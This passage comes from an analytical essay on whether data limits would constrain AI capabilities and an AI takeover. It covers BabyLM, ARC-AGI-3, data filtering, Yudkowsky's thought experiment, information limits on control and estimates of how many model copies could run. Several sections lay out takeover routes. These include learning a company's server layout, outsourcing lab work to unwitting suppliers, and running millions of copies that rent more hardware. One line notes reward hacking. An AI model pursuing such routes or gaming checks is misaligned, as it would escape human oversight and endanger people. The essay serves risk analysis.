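The totals differ so much because they measure different stages of the same process. LeCun counts signals before the brain has done much with them, so a child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in over 100 megabytes even at the lower rate, most of it repetition. Zheng and Meister count the choices a person makes after the brain has discarded nearly all of its input. Speech falls in between, since the speaker has already picked out what seemed worth saying.

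Counting words is the fairest way to compare a child with a language model, because it counts the same kind of material for both. It makes the child look somewhat too efficient, though, because it omits what children see, and they usually hear the word "ball" while looking at one. But people blind from birth, who still have touch and hearing, learn to talk and can become scientists, so a learner can manage without LeCun's terabytes of visual data.

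The figure of 10 bits a second is more useful as a limit on deliberate study. A memory champion needs about 13 seconds to memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards. That order contains about 226 bits of information, so the champion memorises only about 17 bits a second. If facts enter memory at roughly that speed, nobody could memorise much more than a few gigabytes in a lifetime. That total is less than Byrnes's estimate of what a brain stores, but it excludes things people learn without trying, such as how to recognise a face.

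These totals exclude what a baby inherits through its genome. Evolution's long trial and error may partly explain why babies learn quickly, and an AI would have to get the same advantage from its designers or its training.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent published results. The standard texts include speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Wikipedia in simple English. In the third challenge, the organisers limited repetition for the first time, to ten passes through the full word allowance, because no child hears the same sentence dozens of times.

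BLiMP, a grammar test, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a nearly identical pair. Some of the small models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Wilcox (2025) similarly concluded from the first challenge that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles how people learn.

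The small models did worse on almost everything else. They scored below both people and the large Llama model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of basic world knowledge, they scored close to 50%, the result expected from guessing. One of the workshop's award-winning papers found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

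The small models also couldn't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the context window. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test them this way but found that the models had too little training for it. The researchers cite earlier work in which the internal circuits for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A hundred million words is about 133 million tokens, so ten passes through them come to only 1.3 billion. This is probably the small models' most important limit, because a language model handles jobs its developers didn't foresee by learning from the context window.

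Progress has also been slow. In the 100-million-word category, the winning design from 2024 scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, while the best new entry in 2025 scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word category, the new winner beat the old design by one point. A separate category let a large model help train the small one, and the winner used a Llama model to grade stories the small model wrote. This adds little to the small model's word count, but the Llama model had been trained on trillions of words. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a fourth edition with a new category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

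### Getting more out of the same text

BabyLM now limits how many times a model can train on the same text. Kim and colleagues removed that limit and assumed that text was scarce but computing power was unlimited. They took 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, and looked for the lowest loss that training on it could reach with any amount of computation.

The usual approach is to make the model larger and train it on the same text many times. This helps at first, but eventually the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. The lowest loss the researchers reached this way was 3.75.

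They then turned up a setting called weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so makes memorising harder. The largest models needed 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger models kept getting better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of weights. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so 3.43 is the best this method could do with 200 million tokens. The researchers got a further improvement by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. With unlimited models of unlimited size, they estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17. A loss of 3.75 is like guessing evenly among 43 tokens, and 3.17 is like guessing among 24.

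The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that estimate, which assumes infinitely many infinitely large models. The best group the researchers trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, performed as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. The final system can also be smaller. A single 300-million-weight model kept 83% of the benefit of averaging when the researchers trained it on the original text plus text generated by eight other models of the same size.

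The researchers got a larger gain in mathematics. Starting from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, they trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged the results. The group scored 40.6% across three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. But the Llama model had already been trained on trillions of tokens, so this result applies to teaching more mathematics to an extensively trained model. The experiment did not test how much data a new model would need to learn mathematics from scratch.

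The fivefold saving is real progress, but it's small compared with the gap between models and people. The researchers tested corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect about the same saving on larger ones. DeepSeek's corpus, at 33 trillion tokens, is 20,000 times larger than any they tested. If the saving held at that scale, DeepSeek would need about 6.4 trillion tokens, still nearly 50,000 times what a child hears.

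### A tiny model for coloured grids

A much smaller model has done well on puzzles from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that a typical task takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

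*Less is More* (Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights, or 14 MB at two bytes each. The model starts with a draft answer and some working numbers, then runs the same two layers over them repeatedly to improve the answer, which gives it many steps of computation without many weights. It solved about 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, a higher share than several language models with thousands of times as many weights.

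The model learned from roughly a thousand tasks, each of which the training program varied up to a thousand times by recolouring, rotating or flipping the grids. Training also included the worked examples from the test tasks, but not the answers to those tasks. The model is a specialist that can't read text, and a separate version trained on a thousand Sudoku puzzles can do only Sudoku. These results are good evidence that certain kinds of reasoning need very few weights and few original examples. However, a person had to choose the kind of puzzle and collect examples of it.

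### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, by playing against itself and using the rules to determine who won. It still needed a great deal of experience. It played 44 million games in about nine hours, more than 200 times as many as a person would play in fifty years at ten games a day.

A system that practises alone produces both good and bad attempts, so it needs a way to tell them apart without a person looking at each one. Researchers call this a checkable reward. If the check is unreliable, more practice can make the system worse, because it learns to pass the check instead of doing the task.

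Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model in *Absolute Zero*. Their model sets itself small programming problems and tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. Problems it always solves or never solves earn nothing. Otherwise the reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of its attempts that succeed, so a problem it solves one time in four earns 0.75.

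This training used no outside problems or answers, and it raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on coding and mathematics tests by about ten points. The model slightly outperformed similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. It also got better at mathematics although it had practised only on code. The "zero" in the title applies only to this last stage of training. The model came from the Qwen2.5 series, whose developers had already trained it on about 18 trillion tokens.

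This result fits a general pattern that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, in which present reasoning models can automate work in a field if the underlying model already knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. Parts of a takeover attempt might too, since a computer can check whether a simulated break-in succeeded. It's harder to see what could check whether a plan would keep a hostile government from responding.

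People sometimes cite another group of experiments as proof that AI no longer needs much data. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) further trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips. This training, combined with making the model think for longer, raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, from about 27% to 57%. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) got a very similar score with 817 examples.

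These examples mostly taught the models to use what they had already learned. *LIMO* reports that a model of the same size from the older Qwen1.5 series scored only about 10% after training on the same examples. The newer model's main training had included much more text, including more mathematics. The solutions in *s1* also came from Google's Gemini, a stronger model that was itself trained on a vast corpus. The count of 1,000 examples therefore understates how much data the system needed in total.

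Someone who wants to change what an existing model does may need to count only the data used for that change. Once a model has broad knowledge, teaching it a new skill may take a few megabytes of text and less than an hour of computing.

### What ARC-AGI-3 shows about learning on the spot

A system acting in the real world would often have to learn while acting, with no training set for the situation. The foundation behind ARC-AGI designed the benchmark's third version to test this kind of learning, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn from their own actions.

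Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned on earlier ones, and these levels count more toward the score.

For each completed level, the score is

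S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the score would be 1%. (The ratio can't exceed 1.15, so one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result.) In practice the test stops the AI after five times the human number of actions. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would score 4%. The best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, so the models were failing to finish most levels at all.

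Ten people tried each environment, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed all its levels. People can therefore solve every environment, but not necessarily every person can. The human action count for a level likewise comes only from players who finished it.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, or scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which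 came from the same harness as Sol's score.

Performance also depends on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Some of the early failures therefore came from models losing their earlier reasoning, and fixing that took no extra training data.

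Astra was probably learning quickly. The environments in this test were private, and their designers had made them unlike the 25 public ones. On the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes from the games, it invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. Its weights didn't change while it played, so anything it learned about a particular game had to be in its context window.

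Prior training could still explain much of the result. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two versions of the test. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Gemini 3, which referred to colours by the numbers that ARC tasks use for them, though nobody had given it that code. For the third version, developers could have built thousands of similar games in the six months between the launch and Astra's test. ARC Prize doesn't report what OpenAI trained Astra on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from prior training.

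In an early experiment, researchers built a harness for Opus 4.6 around a few public games and tested it on others. In one of these unfamiliar games, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another it scored 0% either way, so the researchers' strategies did not always carry over.

Astra may have learned each new game quickly because it had already learned slowly from many other tasks. This would be different from memorising the answers, and people do something similar, since an adult comes to a new game with years of experience of objects, obstacles and usually other games. But if so, the test measures how little new information a heavily trained system needs, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how little data could produce such a system.

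An AI attempting a takeover would find it very useful to be able to learn something like the layout of a company's servers from a short look around. ARC-AGI-3 is only limited evidence that a system could do this. ARC Prize says that the games are tightly bounded and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also have no opponent who changes the rules after finding an intruder.

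### Which data matters

Two corpora of the same size can produce models with very different dangerous abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of them, they first removed documents about a hazardous scientific subject. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter they used a second model to select which of those to remove. Filtering removed less than a tenth of the documents and added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

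The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about the hazardous subject, but about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests. The filtering also withstood 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens about that subject. The researchers found it over ten times more resistant than safeguards that developers add after training.

Token counts alone would have shown almost none of this difference. By the Chinchilla formula, removing a random tenth of 550 billion tokens would raise the loss by only about 0.006. The filter had its effect because it removed nearly everything on one subject, so the model had no other text to learn it from. This fits Lee's view that knowledge matters more than the amount of data. It also means that adding a small, specialised collection to a model's training data could make the model more dangerous than adding trillions of ordinary web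 pages would.

Filtering is less protective when a model can look things up. When the researchers put the missing information in the context window, the filtered models could use it. A developer who relied on filtering would also have to control what the model could search for or receive from users.

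## Whether reasoning can replace observation and experiment

An AI may lack facts it needs to act, such as the current layout of a company's servers, however much data it has learned from. If a clever enough system could infer nearly all such facts from what it already knew, missing information would hardly slow it down. Otherwise it would need access to the world, and using that access takes time and may attract attention.

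### Physics from three frames of video

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for the power of reasoning in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story with an accompanying argument. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people see stars brighten and dim in a pattern, one star a second. After a month and a half they have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture from another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists use the first picture to guess the shape of that universe's space and the second to guess its laws of motion. The third gives them their first information about acceleration and forces a major revision, but they predict the fifth almost exactly.

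The senders are not very intelligent, and they are probably running our universe as a simulation. They also think far more slowly than the people inside it. In three days of the senders' time, the people persuade them to provide internet access, read their physics papers, send orders to their laboratories, and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials that arrive by mail, which produces tiny machines that build better machines.

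The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

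Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of observation can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. That limit is generous, since 20 bits could narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to one. But an observer learns nothing about a quantity from bits unrelated to it, and nothing new from repeated information.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 by working through what the frames would actually contain. The first few are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its centre shift more than those at its edge, and an AI could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. After that the returns fall quickly, and the 21st frame adds little to the first 20.

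However, the frames don't show that masses attract each other. If two apples fall side by side, they accelerate downwards at the same rate and don't visibly approach each other. By Newton's law, the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is

F = G × m² / r² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of each apple and r is the distance between them. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

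An AI could suppose that the apples fall towards a huge mass outside the picture. That mass would have to be about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The evidence that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit drifted from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree a century, and starlight passing close to the Sun bent by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

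titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. An AI that claimed to have deduced general relativity from them would have found evidence that wasn't there.

### What a prior can and can't do

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. titotal takes the passage to mean that the AI would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be among the theories the AI was considering.

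The weaker claim is more plausible than titotal allows. The accelerating spaceship is close to Einstein's starting idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that knew enough geometry might get from there to general relativity as one candidate among many. But having the right theory somewhere on a long list has little practical use, and titotal is right that what matters is whether the AI could use what it learned from the frames to achieve anything.

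To choose from the list, a learner needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the theories before it sees any evidence. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence under theory A / probability under theory B)

Suppose the learner halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If theory A is 10 bits shorter than theory B, A starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. If both theories predict exactly the same frames, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however many frames the learner sees and however well it thinks. If B is true, the learner will stay confidently wrong until it observes something that A and B predict differently. A single well-chosen experiment could be enough to correct it.

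Yudkowsky treats Solomonoff induction as the upper limit on what anyone could learn from data. This idealised method applies Bayes' rule to every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight, and would need infinite computing power. Defenders of the apple claim argue that the equations of general relativity would fit into about a kilobyte, and a picture holds far more data than that, which is plenty to pick them out. But a hypothesis that predicts the picture also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes much more than a kilobyte. The learner may do better with the wrong physics and a simpler account of the camera.

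A real AI would have read physics textbooks, which report the results of centuries of experiments, while the AI in the example starts with only a preference for short programs and three frames of video. titotal concedes that a real system would be much less constrained, but maintains that some deductions would still be impossible without the right observations and equipment. This limit matters most for facts that nobody has yet recorded.

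### Edison's filaments and Bostrom's Lego

Lee makes a more practical argument in his essay on Understanding AI, which is that some things can only be learned by trying them. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for the light bulb. Soldiers say that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Eric Ries's business book *The Lean Startup* (2011) advises entrepreneurs to sell a basic version of a product early, because that is the only way to find out whether anyone wants it. A chess program can look ahead through possible moves, but Lee thinks there is no equivalent for a battle or a product launch. Real-world trials are slow and require a lot of help, and he doubts that people will help unless they understand what they are doing and why.

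Lee criticizes Bostrom's scenario in which a superintelligence designs microscopic machines, manufactures them in secret, and releases them all over the world at once. Lee isn't sure such machines are physically possible. If they are, he expects them to require years of testing and equipment comparable to the enormously expensive machines that make advanced computer chips.

When Lee put this to Bostrom in an interview, Bostrom agreed that it was a challenge but thought a smarter designer would need fewer tests. If a molecular structure works only when some unknown quantity has exactly the right value, the designer can look for another that works whatever the value is. He compared this to Lego, where a brick clicks into place and nobody has to measure it afterwards.

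Engineers already do something similar. If a cable might hold anything from 5 to 10 tonnes, an engineer can use it to lift 4 tonnes without testing it. To lift 8 tonnes, the engineer must either test the cable or use two. The second cable costs money but removes the need to test.

A tolerant design works only if the engineer knows the range of possible conditions and has thought of everything that could vary. Some goals also have no tolerant design, or only a very expensive one. Bostrom's reply is weakest when the plan faces an opponent, because an opponent who discovers the plan will look for the conditions under which it fails.

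A better designer can also learn more from each test. Suppose exactly one of Edison's 1,600 materials would have worked. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,600, or about 10.6, bits of information. Testing one material at random yields less than a hundredth of a bit on average, because it will almost certainly fail. If each test could rule out half of the remaining materials, 11 tests would be enough. Such tests may not exist, but the example suggests that the number of trials Edison needed is a poor guide to how many a superintelligence would need.

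Intelligence does less to shorten the tests themselves. To check that a filament lasts 1,000 hours, someone has to run it for 1,000 hours or find a reliable way to speed up the wear.

### How much control a bit of information buys

A theorem from physics puts a limit on what anyone can do with information. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied controllers, meaning devices that act on a system to bring it into a desired state, as a thermostat does with a room. They measured uncertainty about the system's state by its entropy,

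H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible state and the sum covers all of them. If there are N equally likely states, the entropy is log₂ N bits. Their result is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I

Here ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, ΔH_blind is the largest reduction a controller could achieve without observing the system, and I is the number of bits of information the controller has about the system's starting state. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit to the entropy reduction that is possible without observation.

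Suppose a lock has ten switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and opens when all ten are down. The switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely arrangements, so the entropy is 10 bits. The controller may flip any of the switches but gets only one attempt.

If an AI can't see the switches, flipping some of them turns one unknown arrangement into another, so the entropy stays at 10 bits. If it can see a switch, it can make sure that switch ends up down.

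| Switches the controller can see | Entropy afterwards | Chance that the lock opens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 |
| 5 | 5 bits | 1 in 32 |
| 9 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 0 bits | Certain |

In this example the controller reaches the theorem's limit exactly, with one bit of entropy removed for each bit observed. (Touchette and Lloyd used a version with a single switch.)

If we add a lever that pushes every switch down, a blind controller can pull it and open the lock without any information. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a controller doesn't need information if it can use an action that takes many starting states to the same final state. Cutting the power to an office is one such action, because it turns off every computer without a battery, whatever the computer was doing.

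Other systems can't be controlled without constant observation. If small differences grow so that the range of possible states doubles at each step, a controller has to observe at least one bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Staying in control of a country might also require constant observation, because people keep reacting to what the controller does.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd's fuller treatment, defines the blind term in the formula as the best result a blind controller could get from any starting distribution, including distributions much more favourable than the real one. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, illustrates this with a game. A computer picks a random string of five 0s and 1s. If the player guesses it, the string changes to 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. A player who can see the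 first four digits reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits. A blind player can reduce it by at most 1 bit, and only if the computer instead chooses between 00000 and one other string with equal probability. The theorem therefore implies that the first player had at least 1.17 bits of information, but the player actually had 4. A controller may need much more information than the theorem's minimum.

The lock example also depends on allowing only one attempt. Someone facing an ordinary lock with 1,024 combinations could try them all in at most 85 minutes, at five seconds each. Each failure gives a little information by ruling out one combination. If the lock shut down after three wrong attempts, the chance of success would be only about 0.3%. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore protect a system much better than the size of the secret alone.

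### Why the theorem gives no minimum for takeover

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, conjectured that an extra bit of observation would add at most one bit of control, measured by how many bits of the outcome someone can choose. The conjecture turned out to be false. Suppose a machine carries out any million-bit instruction that comes with the correct 50-bit password. Someone who has to guess the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right, so on average they control about a billionth of a bit. Learning those 50 bits would raise their control to a million bits.

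This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measured how much a controller reduces uncertainty compared with the best blind controller from any starting point. One possible starting point is a machine whose password never varies, and a blind controller could have that password built in. People also need knowledge beyond the password, both to build the machine and to know which million bits to send. An AI could get much of its knowledge of which bits to send from training.

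Nobody knows how much entropy a takeover would have to remove, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum number of bits. Even if we knew the amount, a takeover might not require much observation, because some actions work without any information and others use a small secret to control a powerful existing machine. Large amounts of data are also easy to get. The 4 MB of text that fills DeepSeek-V4-Pro's context window comes to 32 million bits, or perhaps 4 million after allowing for how predictable English is. Getting the right bits is harder, since 4 million bits of news reports won't contain an administrator's password.

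The theorem also covers only one step, whereas an attempt at takeover would involve many. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) examines how much information about its environment a policy must contain if it earns the highest possible total reward over many steps, whatever the agent's internal design. Applying such a result to takeover would require specifying a model of the world and a reward that represents success, and the answer would depend heavily on both.

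### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

In mathematics, reasoning can often solve problems without observation or experiment. The best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (TNW, 2026) reports that some of the results have no such proof, and that OpenAI warned these could contain errors.

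A mathematician doesn't have to observe anything to find out whether a proof is valid. A biologist can reason about what an enzyme should do, but somebody has to test it to find out whether it does. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen disputed how much of the credit belonged to Claude. The group said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with the model, according to The New York Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

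If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude's reasoning built on years of other people's observations. This fits Lee's view that experiments are the slow part of science. But the case should worry people who find that view reassuring, because the scientists gave Claude their findings, so it didn't need four years or a laboratory of its own to get them. We can't infer from one disputed discovery how often this would happen, or how much Claude added.

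Software falls between the two fields. Someone has to run a program to be sure how it behaves, but the experiment may take only a second, and a failure on a private copy does no harm. An AI could therefore learn by trial and error much faster with software than with enzymes or filaments. The private copy still has to match the real system, including any recent changes to its settings, for the results to apply.

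### Where the missing information could come from

Much of the information an AI might need is already public, including scientific papers, technical manuals and open-source code. The people in Yudkowsky's story deduce a lot from the pictures, but before they build anything, they also read the senders' physics papers and learn more from the experiments described in them than the senders had. An AI could likewise look up Cavendish's result on gravity instead of watching apples fall.

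An AI could ask for other facts, or get them by ordering tests from commercial laboratories, which work for customers they have never met. This weakens Lee's claim that people won't help unless they know why, since people often do one part of a job without knowing what the whole is for. However, the stranger who mixes the vials correctly the first time is fictional, and real laboratory work often fails. A supplier can also check who its customers are and refuse a suspicious order.

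Lee's three examples differ in how much an AI could find out through ordinary online activity. Testing a product is the easiest, because a seller can put two versions of a web page online and see within days which one sells more. Edison's problem would require a laboratory, which an AI might hire. The military plan is the hardest. An AI could study past wars and run simulations, but it couldn't be sure how an enemy would respond to a new kind of attack without trying it, and a failed attempt would warn the enemy.

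Some of the remaining information would be in private files or in people's heads, as Hayek's argument would suggest, and some of it wouldn't exist yet. For instance, officials may not know whether they would shut down a country's data centres in an emergency. An AI could make a better guess by reading more about them, choose a plan that worked either way, or switch to a route that required information that was easier to get. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that any route would require, so nobody can say what fraction is already public.

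## What an AI would have to be able to do to take over

Nobody can list the facts an AI would need to take over, so several researchers have listed the abilities it would need instead. Their lists differ a lot, mainly because the researchers consider different outcomes and make different assumptions about who would help the AI and who would try to stop it.

### Lists of abilities

TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI test results, takes eight dangerous abilities from a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They are hacking, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, a model's awareness of its own situation, and its ability to spread copies of itself. The site lists which of these an AI would need for each of four ways it might take over. Using weapons of mass destruction would require seven of the eight, persuasion would require six,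 and collusion among AIs in powerful positions would require three. An AI that took over by improving itself would need only skill at AI development.

A route that needs one ability isn't necessarily easier than one that needs seven, because the list doesn't include how good an AI would have to be at each ability. AI systems already do some AI development and haven't taken over. They would presumably have to become much better at it, but the site gives no figure for how much better.

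In 2025 the research organisation RAND studied a narrower danger, that an AI might kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three set aside whether an AI would want to do this. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

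They found that extinction would be very hard to cause. Even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. They couldn't rule out extinction through engineered diseases or very potent greenhouse gases. To succeed, an AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction, control the key physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep going without people.

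The first of these is a motive, so it doesn't affect how capable the AI would have to be. The other three probably demand more than takeover would. Much of the difficulty RAND found in causing extinction lies in reaching the last isolated communities, but an AI could control humanity's future with 800,000 people still alive, or eight billion. It might not have to manage without people either, since the survivors could keep the power stations running.

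Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures progress by what would happen if people stopped working. In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three milestones for any industry:

- adequacy, when AI could produce at least something without any people, however slowly;
- parity, when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people;
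- supremacy, when removing the people would speed the work up, as in chess, where a human partner is now only a burden to a computer.

Farming hasn't reached even the first of these. Tractors greatly increase harvests, but if nobody could do farm work, the tractors would sit idle and everyone would starve.

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. She thinks AI is close to adequacy in research and wouldn't be totally shocked if it were already there, which would be hard to tell because nobody would hand research over to agents that could barely manage it. She guesses that parity would come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. By then she expects AIs to learn new skills, including those for running mines and factories, from far less data than current systems need. If she is right,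 AI might need vast amounts of data only until it could help design a system that learns from less.

Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by the time AI reaches her milestone of supremacy in AI production, and she thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to. If takeover is easy by that point, it probably became possible earlier, so this milestone is better understood as an upper limit on the threshold for takeover. Her milestones don't show when takeover first becomes possible.

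### How many copies there could be

Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The compute used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and look for ways to fit more copies onto it.

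Karnofsky's training figure is about 100,000 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A smaller example is closer to present systems, though its figures are still assumptions and don't describe any particular model:

- training takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times California's legal threshold;
- running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which is about right for 100 billion weights in use;
- each copy produces 50 tokens a second, day and night;
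- the developer still has the chips after training and can use them just as efficiently.

Each copy then uses 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP per second, or about 3.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per year. The training compute is therefore enough to run about 1.6 million copies for a year. If training took three months, the same chips could run over six million copies at once.

The table repeats the calculation with figures from earlier in the argument. The DeepSeek row also assumes 50 tokens a second.

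| System | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per second for one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | 2 × 10²² | 10¹⁴ | about 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10¹² | about 63,000 |
| The example above | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | about 1.6 million |
| Karnofsky's human-level AI | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |

For language models, there is a simple relationship between training data and copies. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with N weights in use takes about 6ND operations to train on D tokens and about 2N to produce one. So

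tokens the training compute could produce ≈ 6ND / 2N = 3D

If a dangerous model needs ten times as much training data, its developer will be able to run about ten times as many copies of it at the same speed. A large data requirement protects people until someone meets it, because it delays the system and limits who can build it. Whoever meets it will already have the hardware to run many copies. Byrnes's small program would come with almost no spare hardware, although each copy would need only about one gaming PC. Karnofsky worries about this situation too, and quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

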